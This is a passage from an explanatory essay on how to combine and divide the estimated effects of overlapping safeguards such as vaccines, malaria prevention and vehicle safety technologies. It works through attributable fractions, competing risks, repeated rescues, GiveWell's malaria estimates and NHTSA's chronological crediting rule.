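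The formula also assumes that coverage is unrelated to risk. Suppose that half of the children account for 7,500 of the 10,000 deaths, perhaps because they live far from clean water and clinics. The two interventions avert 1,875 deaths if they both reach only the other half, and 5,625 if they both reach only the high-risk half. Both totals are outside the range in the table, although coverage and effectiveness are the same. Remote families are often both the hardest to reach and the most at risk, so the formula will often overstate the number of lives saved.

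Bed nets and seasonal malaria medicine, which health workers give to young children during the months when malaria is common, raise the same problem. Parents who live near a clinic or worry more about malaria may be more likely to obtain both. But distributors may avoid places that already have one of them. Suppose that 1,000 children would die of malaria without either, the medicine prevents 75% of deaths among children who take it, nets prevent 40% among children who sleep under them, and each reaches half of the children.

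| | Distributed independently | The same half receive both | Each child receives exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined effect | 500 | 425 | 575 |
| Last-in effect of the medicine | 300 | 225 | 375 |
| Last-in effect of the nets | 125 | 50 | 200 |

The combined effect differs by at most 15% from the estimate that assumes independence. But the last-in effect of the nets ranges from 50 to 200 deaths averted, so the cost of saving a life by adding nets could vary by a factor of four. Assuming independence may therefore be good enough for estimating the combined effect but too crude for deciding whether to add the weaker safeguard.

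The medicine could also affect how many children sleep under nets. Parents might use nets less because the medicine already protects their children, or more because the health workers who bring it remind them to. Net coverage measured before the medicine arrived would then be inaccurate once both were in use.

### Attributable fractions and the product formula

Attributable fractions raise the same problem because they can sum to more than 100%, as in the example of smoking and hepatitis C. Suppose 90 people die in a population where everyone has two risk factors, each of which triples the risk of dying. Only 10 would have died if nobody had either factor. Each factor has an attributable fraction of 67%, because removing it alone would leave 30 deaths. Removing both would prevent 80 deaths, or 89%.

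Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024), in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, give the usual formula for combining attributable fractions (AF):

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − AF₁) × (1 − AF₂) × …

This is the residual method, using attributable fractions instead of coverage times effectiveness. In their example, fractions of 40% and 50% combine to 70%, because the second risk factor accounts for half of the 60% that remains after removing the first. The formula also gives the correct 89% in the example with 90 deaths.

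The formula requires that the risk factors are uncorrelated, neither changes the effect of the other, and neither acts through the other. Suppose each risk factor still triples the risk but affects only half the population. If they occur independently, removing either would avert 50% of deaths and removing both would avert 75%, as the formula predicts. If the same half has both, removing either would avert 60% and removing both would avert 80%, but the formula gives 84%. Rigaud and colleagues therefore recommend using the joint distribution of exposures, which researchers can obtain from studies that measure several exposures in the same people.

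Published fractions can fail to add up even when nobody has both exposures. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, give an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer and a different 30% have one that triples it. They calculate each fraction with Levin's formula, which uses the share of the population exposed, *p*, and the relative risk, RR (the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it):

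AF = *p*(RR − 1) / [1 + *p*(RR − 1)]

This gives fractions of 0.167 and 0.375, which sum to 0.542. The joint fraction is only 0.445. The product formula gives 0.479, which is also too high.

The gap comes from how Erren and Morfeld calculated the fractions, though they present it as evidence that attributable fractions do not add up across exposures. Suppose a population has 1,800 cases of cancer and would have 1,000 without either exposure. Removing the first exposure would prevent 200 cases, or 11.1% of the 1,800. Removing the second would prevent 600, or 33.3%. These fractions add up to the joint fraction of 44.4%. Levin's formula gives 16.7% for the first exposure because it divides the 200 cases by 1,200, the number that would occur if nobody had the second exposure. Miettinen's formula, also in the paper, uses the share of cases with the exposure instead of the share of the population,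 and gives the correct 11.1% and 33.3%.

So a sum that is too high does not prove that two risk factors overlap, because dividing by the wrong total can also produce one. When a disease is infectious, two safeguards can overlap even if nobody has both. If half of a population receives one vaccine and the other half receives another, each vaccine reduces transmission to everyone, leaving fewer infections for the other to prevent.

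### When safeguards change each other's effects

Joint coverage data cannot show whether a safeguard works as well in combination as it does alone. In the hypothetical factorial trial described earlier, 100 people died with neither safeguard, 50 with A alone and 60 with B alone. If each safeguard reduced deaths by the same proportion in combination as alone, 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 people would have died with both, but 40 did. Everyone in that group had both safeguards, so uneven coverage cannot explain the difference.

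Multiplying the remaining risks from two safeguards can give the wrong total because average effectiveness does not show who benefits. A drug that prevents 50% of deaths may halve every patient's risk, or it may save every patient with a mild infection and none with a severe one. Suppose two drugs each save every patient with a mild infection, and these patients would otherwise account for half of the deaths. Giving both drugs to everyone then prevents 50% of deaths, not the 75% calculated by multiplication (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). If the second drug instead saves every patient with a severe infection, the two together prevent every death.

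For risk factors, Rigaud and colleagues recommend replacing the product of two relative risks with a single relative risk for each combination of exposures. They know of few cases where researchers have measured such a combined risk accurately, so anyone who multiplies is usually relying on an assumption that nobody has tested for that combination.

Multiplying also fails when one intervention works partly through another. Vivarium's *Double Counting Issues*, a guide for people who build health simulations, gives the example of cash transfers and nutritional supplements, both of which reduce wasting (dangerously low weight for height) in children. Families may spend some of the cash on food with the same nutrients as the supplements. Suppose 1,000 children would die without help, and supplements alone would prevent 20% of the deaths and cash alone 30%. Of the 300 deaths prevented by cash,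 200 would be prevented because families would buy equivalent supplements, and 100 by their other purchases. If children gain nothing from a second supply of the same nutrients, providing both cash and supplements would still prevent only 300 deaths, leaving 700. Multiplying the separate effects would give 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 560 deaths, crediting the programmes with 140 lives they did not save.

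The solution is to combine the supplements with only the part of the cash transfer's effect that does not depend on them, which gives 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 700. Rigaud and colleagues describe the same approach for green space, which may lower the risk of lung cancer partly by reducing air pollution. Researchers estimate the effect green space has other than by reducing air pollution, then combine it with the effect of removing the pollution. The share of green space's effect that comes from reducing pollution may differ between places, since it can depend on how much of the pollution comes from traffic.

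Sometimes one intervention contains another. For example, some supplements for pregnant women contain only iron and folic acid, while others add more micronutrients. Vivarium models the effect of the supplement with more micronutrients relative to the one with only iron and folic acid, so it counts the benefit of iron and folic acid only once.

### How multiplication compares with observed effects on roads

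Road engineers often make several improvements at the same place, so they have had to test how well multiplying the separate effects predicts the combined effect. Each measure has a crash modification factor, the number by which it multiplies expected crashes, so a factor of 0.86 means 14% fewer crashes. The evidence mostly concerns crashes rather than deaths, but the problem of combining effects is the same.

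Elvik (2009), in *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects of road safety measures*, compared multiplication with a model in which the most effective measure weakens the others. Few studies had examined several measures introduced at the same locations, and their results were consistent with both models. However, a study of a road safety programme in Victoria, Australia, between 1990 and 1996 indicated that measures are less effective in combination.

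In the weakened-effect model, the combined factor is (F₁ × F₂) raised to the power F₁, where F₁ is the factor for the more effective measure. For two measures that each reduce crashes by 30%, it gives a combined reduction of 39%. Multiplying the factors gives 51%, adding the reductions gives 60%, and counting only the better measure gives 30%. The choice of method matters much less for small effects. Two reductions of 5% combine to between 5% and 10% under all four methods.

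The National Academies note that Elvik's formula has no theoretical justification, and it can give implausible results. For example, it combines reductions of 30% and 5% into one of 25%, less than the first measure achieves alone. The Academies still conclude in the guidelines that it is generally the most accurate method when both measures reduce crashes, although no method is best in every case.

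Gross and Hamidi (2011), in *Investigation of Existing and Alternative Methods for Combining Multiple CMFs*, tested multiplication on wider road shoulders and rumble strips, the grooves that alert drivers who drift out of their lane. The factors were 0.86 for wider shoulders alone and 0.85 for rumble strips alone, so multiplying predicts 0.73, a 27% reduction in crashes. One study of the two measures together found 0.63, a 37% reduction, and another found 0.81, a 19% reduction.

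The prediction of 0.73 is itself uncertain. Gross and Hamidi's standard errors for the separate factors give it a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.89, assuming the errors are independent. Both observed results are inside that interval, so this comparison cannot show whether multiplication is wrong.

Other evidence suggests that multiplication can overstate or understate the combined effect of two measures. Gross and Hamidi report that Turner compared several methods with data from New Zealand and found that all of them overestimated the reduction in crashes. He suggested counting only two-thirds of the reduction that multiplication predicts. For shoulders and rumble strips, that would give a factor of 0.82, a smaller effect than either study observed. But *Estimating the Combined Effect of Multiple Countermeasures* (Gross, 2025) lists an estimate of 0.61 for the same pair, a larger effect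 than multiplication predicts. A plausible reason is that a wider shoulder gives drivers room to recover after the rumble strips alert them. A standard discount for overlap would understate the combined effect of measures that help each other in this way.

### When to multiply and what to report otherwise

The best estimate of the combined effect comes from comparing places or people that had all the safeguards with similar ones that had none. Gross recommends using such an estimate for road measures whenever one exists. The estimate already includes any overlap or reinforcement between the safeguards, but it applies only to that combination and may not hold where coverage or risks differ.

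Without a joint estimate, the evaluator should first check whether the safeguards prevent different kinds of death. If they do, their effects add. Road safety guidance has been confusing because "independent" has two meanings. It can mean that two measures prevent different crashes, in which case the reductions are added. It can also mean that each measure removes the same percentage of crashes whether or not the other is present, in which case the fractions of crashes that remain are multiplied. Gross and Hamidi recommended multiplying the factors for total crashes when measures target different types of crash, but Gross now recommends adding the reductions when there is no overlap.

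Multiplying is reasonable when safeguards act on the same cause of death, work by separate mechanisms, and each have a known effect that is unlikely to depend on the other. If surveys provide the share of people with both safeguards, the evaluator should use it. Assuming independence becomes riskier with each safeguard added. The US Federal Highway Administration reports a recommendation to multiply no more than three factors, and urges caution when measures target the same type of crash.

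When joint data are missing, the honest result is a range. Elvik (2014) reaches this conclusion for road safety policy, partly because interactions between measures are poorly understood. The right bounds depend on what is unknown:

- If only joint coverage is unknown, calculate the total with as few people as possible receiving both safeguards, and then with as many as possible. In the diarrhoea example, this gives 3,750 to 5,000 deaths averted.
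- If the joint effect is also unknown, the lower bound is the first-in effect of the more effective safeguard, and the upper bound is the sum of the first-in effects, up to the total number of deaths. This gives 2,500 to 5,000. The lower bound holds if adding a safeguard never increases deaths, and the upper bound holds if the safeguards do not strengthen each other.

The second range becomes very wide as the number of safeguards grows. For ten safeguards that would each avert 10% of deaths alone, multiplying gives a combined effect of 65%, but the bounds run from 10% to 100%. Measuring the effect of the whole set would then be more useful than refining the ten separate estimates.

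For the two diarrhoea interventions, a published result could read: "Together, the interventions averted an estimated 4,375 deaths if receiving one was unrelated to receiving the other, and between 3,750 and 5,000 depending on how many children received both. We assumed that each intervention was equally effective with and without the other, and that coverage was unrelated to a child's risk of dying."

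## Adding up safeguards that act at different times

When two safeguards prevent the same kind of death, the first leaves fewer deaths for the second to avert. If the second guards against a later danger instead, it has more people to protect because the first has kept some of them alive. A child who survives Hib meningitis can still die of measles, so separate counts for the two vaccines can include the same child twice. Statisticians call such dangers competing risks, because a person who dies of one cannot die of the other.

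### Two dangers in succession

Suppose 1,000 children face two dangers, each of which kills 10% of those who reach it, and a perfect safeguard exists against each. With neither safeguard, the earlier danger kills 100 children and the later one kills 90 of the remaining 900, for a total of 190 deaths. With only one safeguard, all 1,000 children face the other danger and 100 die. Adding the second safeguard prevents those 100 deaths, so each safeguard has a last-in effect of 100. These effects sum to 200, but the combined effect is 190. The difference is the ten children who would have died of the later danger if they had survived the earlier one. Both counts include them because they need both safeguards to survive.

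The error is small because the example assumes that children who would die of the earlier danger are no more likely than others to die of the later one. If the same 100 children are vulnerable to both, perhaps because they are malnourished, the error is ten times larger.

| | Different children are vulnerable to each danger | The two vulnerabilities are unrelated | The same children are vulnerable to both |
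|---|---|---|---|
| Children vulnerable to both dangers | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Deaths with neither safeguard | 200 | 190 | 100 |
| Deaths with only one safeguard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths with both safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of last-in effects | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Combined effect | 200 | 190 | 100 |

The sum is too high by the number of children vulnerable to both dangers. If *N* children face dangers with risks *q*₁ and *q*₂, and a child vulnerable to one is *r* times as likely as the average child to be vulnerable to the other, that number is

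*N* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *r*.

When deaths are rare, the percentage by which the sum of the last-in effects exceeds the combined effect depends almost entirely on *r*. Suppose that 100,000 children face two dangers that each kill 1%, so the last-in effects sum to 2,000 lives. If the vulnerabilities are unrelated, only ten children need both safeguards, and the sum is 0.5% higher than the combined effect. If the same 1,000 children are vulnerable to both dangers, the sum is twice the combined effect. An evaluator who has only the last-in effects cannot tell these cases apart, because the effects are the same in each.

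With enough dangers, the last-in effects can sum to more than the number of people at risk. If 1,000 children face eleven dangers that would each kill 10% of them without a safeguard, the last-in effects sum to 1,100 lives. Similarly, several safeguards against successive risks could each save the same civilisation, so their last-in effects would sum to more than one civilisation saved.

### How separate disease models miss the overlap

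The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium explains in its report on double counting how this error enters its estimates. Each of its models tracks one disease and uses United Nations population data for deaths from all other causes. Those data already reflect the other vaccines, so when researchers remove the Hib vaccine from a Hib model, the effect of the measles vaccine remains even though no one chose to keep it.

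Researchers could easily correct the total if they knew which children would die only of measles, which would die of measles if saved from Hib, and so on. Ten diseases give 1,024 possible combinations, even without counting the order in which they occur. Nobody can observe which combination applies to a particular child.

The consortium considers three remedies. The most complete is a single model that tracks deaths from all ten diseases and compares a world with all the vaccines to a world with none. This would give the combined effect directly, but the consortium thinks it is unlikely to be feasible, given current scientific knowledge and how its research groups are organised.

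A more practical remedy is to run the existing models in a chain. The researchers choose an order of priority for the vaccines, run the model for the first disease, and pass the resulting population to the model for the next. In the example of 1,000 children, adding the safeguard against the earlier danger first reduces deaths from 190 to 100, preventing 90. Adding the other prevents the remaining 100, which gives the correct total of 190. Reversing the order swaps the two figures but leaves the total unchanged. The consortium expected practical difficulties, partly because some vaccines, such as the one against human papillomavirus (HPV), are given mainly to girls. Every model earlier in the chain would then have to track boys and girls separately, or the researchers would have to assume how many of each survived.

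The consortium expects chaining to eliminate double counting, but that depends on what the models pass to each other. If they pass only the number of survivors by age and sex, chaining corrects for the number of people exposed to the later danger but not for differences in risk between them. Suppose that, of 1,000 children, the same 100 are vulnerable to both dangers. With no safeguards, the earlier danger kills all 100, and the later one kills none of the remaining 900. A chained model that applies the usual 10% risk to those 900 would predict another 90 deaths, giving a combined effect of 190 when the true figure is 100.

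### A product formula and its denominator

The third remedy requires no new model runs. For each vaccine, the researchers divide the deaths it averts by deaths from all causes to get the fraction of deaths averted. They then combine the fractions using the product formula for attributable fractions, subtracting each fraction from one, multiplying the results together, and subtracting that product from one.

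The consortium's report has a sum in this formula where it should have a product. With ten vaccines that each avert 1% of deaths, the printed version gives 1 − 9.9, or minus 890%. It must be a misprint, because the report gives the formula for attributable fractions correctly and presents this one as its counterpart.

The correct version still underestimates the deaths averted in the example with 190 deaths. Each safeguard averts 100 deaths, so each fraction is 100/190, or 52.6%. The formula gives a total fraction of 1 − 0.474 × 0.474 = 77.6%, or about 147 deaths averted, which is 43 too few. It applies the second safeguard's 52.6% only to the 90 deaths that remain after the first. That would make sense if both safeguards acted on the same deaths, but here they act on different dangers and together prevent all 190.

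The answer also depends on which deaths go into the denominator. All 1,000 children will eventually die, so an evaluator who counts deaths over whole lifetimes would divide by 1,000. Each fraction is then 10%, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and the formula gives the correct 190. But it also gives 190 when the same 100 children are vulnerable to both dangers and the true combined effect is 100.

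The consortium proposed the formula as a check on how serious double counting was. It expected the formula's result to be too low, so it treated the gap between the simple sum and that result as the maximum possible double counting. If the gap was trivial, no further work would be needed. But with lifetime deaths as the denominator, the gap in the example is 10 even when the true amount of double counting is 100. The gap would be smallest, and so most reassuring, when deaths from other causes are common, whether or not the vaccines keep saving the same children.

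If the check suggested a problem, the consortium planned to chain the models for measles, pneumococcal disease and Hib in a country where all three vaccines save many lives, such as Nigeria. These vaccines mostly avert deaths among children under five, so they are the most likely to overlap.

### What the consortium's later estimates show

In *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens*, Li, Mukandavire and colleagues (2021) published the consortium's estimate of 69 million deaths averted and considered competing risks. In the 98 countries they studied, about 4.9% of children born in 2019 were expected to die before age five, including about 0.7% from the ten diseases. They argue that with risks this low, competing causes of death have a negligible effect on their mortality estimates. They still added the deaths averted across vaccines, reasoning that one child's life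 can be saved several times.

That total counts a child twice if vaccines save the child from two diseases. The figure of 0.7% also describes a world with vaccines, but the possible overlap depends on how many deaths the vaccines avert. Li and colleagues estimate that mortality before age five would be 45% higher without vaccination, so the vaccines save roughly 2.2% of children. If a child saved from one disease faced only the average risk from the others, repeat rescues would account for no more than about 1% of the averted deaths. If the child faced ten times the average risk, they could account for about 10%. Calling the overlap "negligible" is therefore right if risk is spread evenly, but Li and colleagues say that none of their models accounts for a correlation between access to health care and the risk of disease.

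The consortium has since corrected one of its totals for double counting. Toor and colleagues grouped children by vaccine coverage, worked out how the burden of disease was divided between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and recalculated total deaths across the ten diseases. This gave an estimate of 52 million deaths averted before age five (95% credible interval 41 to 69 million). Li and colleagues had added across vaccines and obtained 65 million (48 to 83 million) for children born in the same years.

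The corrected total is a fifth lower, even though it covers 14 more countries. The whole difference can't be attributed to double counting, because the later work also used newer population data and coverage forecasts and some different models. The two intervals also overlap. Measuring the effect of double counting would require both totals from the same model runs.

Grouping children by vaccine coverage would not by itself identify the frailest children among those who received the same vaccines. Echeverria-Londono, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *How can the public health impact of vaccination be estimated?* that the consortium's methods for crediting each year's vaccinations do not capture the clustering of vaccination and health care. They suggest extending those methods to allow for campaigns that vaccinate the same people repeatedly.

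### How many times one life can be saved

The consortium's models cover ten diseases, but people can escape death many more than ten times over a lifetime. In *Repeated Resuscitation*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) worked out how often this must happen when death rates fall at every age.

Their model starts with an old death rate at age *x*, μ(*x*), and a lower new rate, μ(*x*) − λ(*x*). It treats the difference, λ(*x*), as a rate of lifesaving. At each age, some of the people who would have died under the old rates are rescued and returned to the population. The model then groups everyone by how many times they have been rescued.

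Let *l*(*x*) be the share of people who would survive to age *x* at the old rates, and *l*ᵢ(*x*) the share who are alive at the new rates after exactly *i* rescues. People leave each group at the old rate μ(*x*), either because they die or because a rescue moves them to the next group. For every group after the first, this gives

change in *l*ᵢ(*x*) with age = λ(*x*) × *l*ᵢ₋₁(*x*) − μ(*x*) × *l*ᵢ(*x*).

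The group with no rescues shrinks exactly as the whole population would have done at the old rates, so *l*₀(*x*) = *l*(*x*). To find the others, write each *l*ᵢ(*x*) as *l*(*x*) multiplied by an unknown factor. Since *l*(*x*) itself falls at the rate μ(*x*), the terms with μ(*x*) cancel, and each factor grows at λ(*x*) times the factor before it. Let Λ(*x*) be the total of λ from birth to age *x*. The factors are then 1, Λ, Λ²/2, Λ³/6 and so on, which gives

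*l*ᵢ(*x*) = *l*(*x*) × Λ(*x*)ⁱ / *i*!

Here *i*! means *i* × (*i* − 1) × … × 1. Adding all the groups gives *l*(*x*) × e^Λ(*x*), which must equal survival at the new rates. So Λ(*x*) is the natural logarithm of new survival divided by old survival, and two life tables are enough to calculate it. It is also the average number of times that people alive at age *x* have been rescued.

At the death rates of 1900, 1,719 of every 100,000 women born in the United States would reach age 90. At the rates of 1980, 18,933 would do so, an increase of 17,214. Λ is the logarithm of 18,933/1,719, or about 2.4. The model implies that, of the 17,214 additional women, 4,124 escaped death once, 4,947 twice, 6,330 three or four times, and 1,813 at least five times. The women alive at 90 would have had about 45,400 rescues in total, more than two and a half for each additional survivor.

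In the model, repeated rescues can be common even when risk is not concentrated. If death rates halve at every age, half of all people escape when they would otherwise have died, half of those escape again, and so on. Half the population is never rescued, a quarter is rescued once, an eighth twice, and an eighth three or more times. The average is one rescue per person, but the people rescued three or more times account for half of all rescues.

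Counts of additional survivors add up when each comparison begins where the previous one ended. Vaupel and Yashin calculate that 1,478 more women per 100,000 would reach age 100 at 1980 rates than at 1900 rates, and 10,722 more at the rates projected for 2050 than at 1980 rates. The increase from 1900 to 2050 is the sum, 12,200. Counts of women who reach 100 after five or more rescues do not add up, because many women would have some of their rescues before 1980 and some after. There are 609 such women in the comparison of 1980 with 1900 and 346 in that of 2050 with 1980, but 6,585 over the whole period.

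### Whether the saved face average risk

All these figures are based on the assumption that a person who has just escaped death has the same chance of surviving as anyone else of the same age. Vaupel and Yashin made this assumption to keep the model simple. They point out that differences in people's frailty would change the results.

If people who escape death are frailer than average, it takes more rescues to produce the same number of additional survivors. In the example of 1,000 children, 200 rescues leave 190 additional children alive when the two vulnerabilities are unrelated, but only 100 when the same children are vulnerable to both. The figure of 45,400 rescues could therefore be too low. The assumption that rescued people are no frailer than average is more plausible for accidents than for chronic illness, since someone who survives a car crash because of a seat belt may be as healthy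 as anyone else, while someone who survives heart failure usually is not.

Standard calculations of life expectancy contain the same assumption. Vaupel (2005), in *Lifesaving, lifetimes and lifetables*, gives an example in which people at a certain age can expect to live ten more years, and a new treatment saves 1% of them. The usual calculation raises life expectancy at that age by a tenth of a year (1% of ten years). But if everyone the treatment saves dies a year later, the true gain is a hundredth of a year. The published life expectancy would overstate the gain tenfold, even though the count of deaths averted in the first year was correct.

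Those postponed deaths would show up in later death counts. Vaupel describes how deaths at each age can keep changing for years after conditions improve, even if conditions then stay constant, because people who survived the first year die later. Evaluators can look for this in trials, because if a safeguard only postpones deaths, death rates in the protected group should rise above those in the comparison group once the safeguard stops.

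### Protecting the same children from malaria every year

The problem affects charities that protect the same children year after year. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their cost-effectiveness, examined it for seasonal malaria medicine. Its usual calculation assumes that each year of treatment saves different children.

In a simplified version of that calculation, one million children receive the medicine every year until age five. Without it, 0.5% would die each year of malaria or its indirect effects. The medicine halves that risk, so it averts 2,500 deaths a year, or 12,500 over five years. If it saves the same 2,500 children every year, the total is only 2,500 children, 80% fewer. Even that total is right only if the medicine never fails a child it saved in an earlier year.

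GiveWell's best guess is 11,131. GiveWell departs from the usual calculation by concentrating the risk in the youngest children and by assuming that 20% of the deaths averted in each year after the first are of children the medicine also saved the year before.

| Year of treatment | Risk of death without the medicine | Deaths averted | Deaths averted, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13% | 5,654 | 5,654 |
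| 2 | 0.74% | 3,684 | 2,947 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 1,735 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 903 | 722 |
| 5 | 0.10% | 525 | 420 |
| Total | 2.50% | about 12,500 | 11,131 |

Double counting is limited because the risk is concentrated in early childhood. The first year accounts for 45% of the averted deaths, and none of those can be repeats. Even if every child rescued later had already been saved once, the programme would save 5,654 children rather than 2,500.

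The result is more sensitive to the assumed overlap. Each additional ten percentage points of overlap lowers the total by about 685 children. At 40%, which GiveWell considers high but plausible, the total is 9,761, or 22% below the usual calculation. GiveWell's best guess gives a total 11% below the usual calculation.

Nobody can tell which children a preventive medicine saved, so GiveWell based its 20% figure on children who had recently left hospital after severe malaria or anaemia. It cites Kwambai and colleagues (2023), who found that 9.3% of young Kenyan children treated for severe anaemia died within a year of leaving hospital. GiveWell puts the usual annual risk of death at about 0.35%. It assumed from this and similar evidence that children saved in one year are about 40 times as likely as others to die in the next, which corresponds to an overlap of roughly 20% between the first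 two years.

Despite this large difference in risk, the overlap is small because deaths are rare. If the saved children faced only average risk, a programme that saved 0.25% of children each year would save about six in a million in both the first year and the second. Even if that number is multiplied by 40, most of the second year's deaths are still among children whom the medicine had not saved before.

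The hospital evidence is an imperfect guide. Children who have been severely ill may have lasting damage that preventing the infection would have avoided. They may also have gained some immunity, which would make them safer than children protected by the medicine. The model's structure is also imperfect. GiveWell assumes that the higher risk lasts only one year, which probably understates how often the same child is saved more than once. But holding the overlap at 20% while malaria deaths become rarer implies that children saved in the third year are 144 times as likely as others to die in the fourth, which probably overstates it. GiveWell assumes that these errors roughly cancel.

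The figure of 11,131 counts every child whom the medicine ever saves, including any who die of malaria in a later year. In the second year, 737 of the averted deaths are among children already saved in the first. If the medicine halves the risk for these children as it does for others, another 737 children saved in the first year die in the second despite taking it. Subtracting such deaths in every year leaves about 9,760 children alive at the end of the programme because of the medicine. This number, rather than 11,131, is the combined effect of the five years of treatment, and it almost exactly matches GiveWell's figure for 40% overlap.

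GiveWell also looked for signs that preventing malaria merely postpones deaths. It reviewed 13 trials of preventive medicine that followed children after treatment stopped. Most found no rebound in severe malaria, hospital admissions or deaths, but many were too small to detect one. Long-term studies of bed nets are somewhat more informative. Fink and colleagues (2022) followed children in Tanzania for 22 years. Between age five and adulthood, those who had often slept under treated nets when very young died at 0.93 times the rate of the other children (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.49). If nets had only postponed deaths, the ratio should have been above one. But the interval is wide enough to include a substantial rebound, and families chose whether to use nets.

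This evidence supports GiveWell's view that the usual total is not several times too high, but it is too weak to distinguish a 10% error from a 20% error.

### Counting years of life instead

An evaluator can avoid counting the same child more than once by choosing a fixed age, such as five, and counting the additional children alive at that age. A child saved several times before then counts as one survivor. However, this method gives a safeguard full credit for postponing a death from age four to six but no credit for postponing one from age two to four.

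Counting years of life avoids that problem. The years gained are the difference between the total years people live with the safeguards and without them. Calculating this does not require knowing who was saved or how often. The total can be the same whether a few people gain many years each or many people gain a few.

Separate figures for years gained can still overlap. Suppose the child would die at three months without the Hib vaccine, at 15 months with the Hib vaccine but not the measles vaccine, and at 60 years with both. Removing the Hib vaccine shortens the child's life by 59.75 years, and removing only the measles vaccine shortens it by 58.75. These sum to 118.5 years, almost twice the 59.75 that the child gains from the two vaccines together.

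To make the figures add up, the evaluator has to credit each rescue only with the years until the next death it does not prevent. If the Hib vaccine comes first, it adds one year, and the measles vaccine adds the other 58.75. If the measles vaccine comes first, it adds nothing, because the child still dies of Hib, and the Hib vaccine then adds all 59.75. The total is right either way, but each vaccine's share depends entirely on the order.

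Schmertmann (2020), in *Revivorship and life lost to mortality*, shows how much less each rescue can add when the same people are saved repeatedly. At the death rates of Danish women in 1970, life expectancy at birth was 76.3 years. Reviving every woman the first time she died would add 11.2 years. Reviving her a second time would add only 5.0 more, and a third time about 3.3. Someone who counted two rescues per woman and valued each at 11.2 years would report a gain of 22.4 years, when the true gain is 16.2. Schmertmann assumes that each revived woman faces the average risk for her age, so later revivals add less only because they happen at older ages. If the women who needed reviving were frailer, each revival would add even less.

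Counting years of life instead of lives does not resolve the overlap between redundant safeguards. An evaluator using first-in effects would still credit both a bed net and a malaria medicine with all of the same child's remaining years. The evaluator also has to estimate how long people live after a rescue, which requires the same information about frailty as before. For childhood safeguards, those lifespans may take decades to observe.

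Counting years of life also raises an ethical question. GiveWell gives more weight to saving a five-year-old than a 50-year-old, partly because the child has more years left to live. Within an age group, it treats everyone it saves as having average life expectancy. If it used each group's actual life expectancy, a programme that postponed deaths by only a year would rightly count for less than one that gave children a full life. But a child saved in Burkina Faso would also count for less than a child saved in Sweden, because children in Sweden live longer on average. GiveWell is uncomfortable with penalising people twice for living in poverty.

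That is a good reason not to value lives strictly by the years people have left, but it doesn't justify assuming that frail children will live to an average age. An evaluator can report the expected years gained as accurately as possible, then state separately how much weight those years receive and why. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a programme scores well because the children it saves live long lives or because the evaluator counted them as if they would.

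## Dividing the total among the safeguards

Agencies use different rules to divide a combined effect among safeguards, and a safeguard can receive more than twice as much credit under one rule as under another.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) divides lives saved among the main safety technologies in cars. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, explains NHTSA's rule with an example of 1,000 drivers who die in frontal collisions with other vehicles while driving cars with 1960 technology and not wearing seat belts. Kahane then adds three technologies in the order manufacturers introduced them. The first is a steering column that absorbs energy when the driver hits it.

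| Technology added | Share of remaining deaths averted | Deaths remaining | Lives credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | – |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns (1960s) | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point seat belts (1970s) | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bags (1990s) | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The combined effect is 619 lives.

### Removing the newest technology first

NHTSA can't observe the 1,000 deaths that would have happened without the technologies. It has records only of the deaths that did happen, so it runs the calculation backwards. It starts with the 381 recorded deaths and removes the newest technology first:

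1. Air bags avert 25.3% of deaths, so the 381 are the other 74.7%. Without air bags there would have been 381 / 0.747 = 510 deaths, and air bags get credit for 129 lives.
2. Without belts as well, there would have been 510 / 0.58 = 879 deaths, so belts get 369.
3. With rigid steering columns too, there would have been 879 / 0.879 = 1,000 deaths, so the columns get 121.

Kahane calls this "a leap of faith" because nobody can identify the drivers who survived. But it does not count anyone twice, because NHTSA measured each percentage in cars that already had the older technologies. The agency compared cars built just before a technology arrived with cars built just after. The air bag estimate comes from belted drivers in cars with energy-absorbing columns, and the belt estimate comes from cars that had the columns but almost never had air bags. The main advantage of the chronological rule is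 that these comparisons supply the death counts it needs.

The order is less clear than the dates in the table suggest. NHTSA generally dates a technology by the first model year in which at least half of new cars had it, which puts belts in 1974 and air bags in 1992. But a belt protects only people who wear it, and many Americans started wearing one after 1992. For a driver who first buckled up in a car with air bags, the belt came last. Counting belts last in Kahane's example would credit them with 276 lives instead of 369, and air bags with 222 instead of 129. Crash records do not show when a driver started wearing a belt.

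The rule can also give credit to equipment that is no longer there. Curtain air bags, which drop down over the side windows, may have led manufacturers to remove some of the head padding. NHTSA's calculation first removes the curtains from such a car, assuming that all the padding is still there, then removes the padding and credits it with saving lives. Kahane acknowledges that this may understate the lives saved by the curtains, although the combined total for curtains and padding is right.

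### What NHTSA's totals count

In 2004, NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved 328,551 lives from 1960 to 2002. Kahane's 2015 estimate is 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The totals are comparable because the method is the same and nearly all of the difference, 281,042 lives, comes from the ten added years. The other 3,908 come from raising the estimate for 1960 to 2002 to 332,459, mainly because NHTSA had since evaluated several technologies that were already in some cars by 2002.

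One of them was electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car is about to lose its grip on the road. Kahane shows how including it changes the credit for the other technologies. Suppose that 100 belted drivers die in frontal collisions, in cars with all the technologies in the example. The earlier model estimates that 263 would have died without the technologies, and credits air bags with 34 lives, belts with 97 and columns with 32. If the cars also have stability control, and it averts 16% of such deaths, that estimate rises to 313. Stability control is credited with 19 lives, but the credit for air bags also rises to 40, for belts to 116 and for columns to 38. So 31 of the 50 additional lives are credited to technologies that have not changed.

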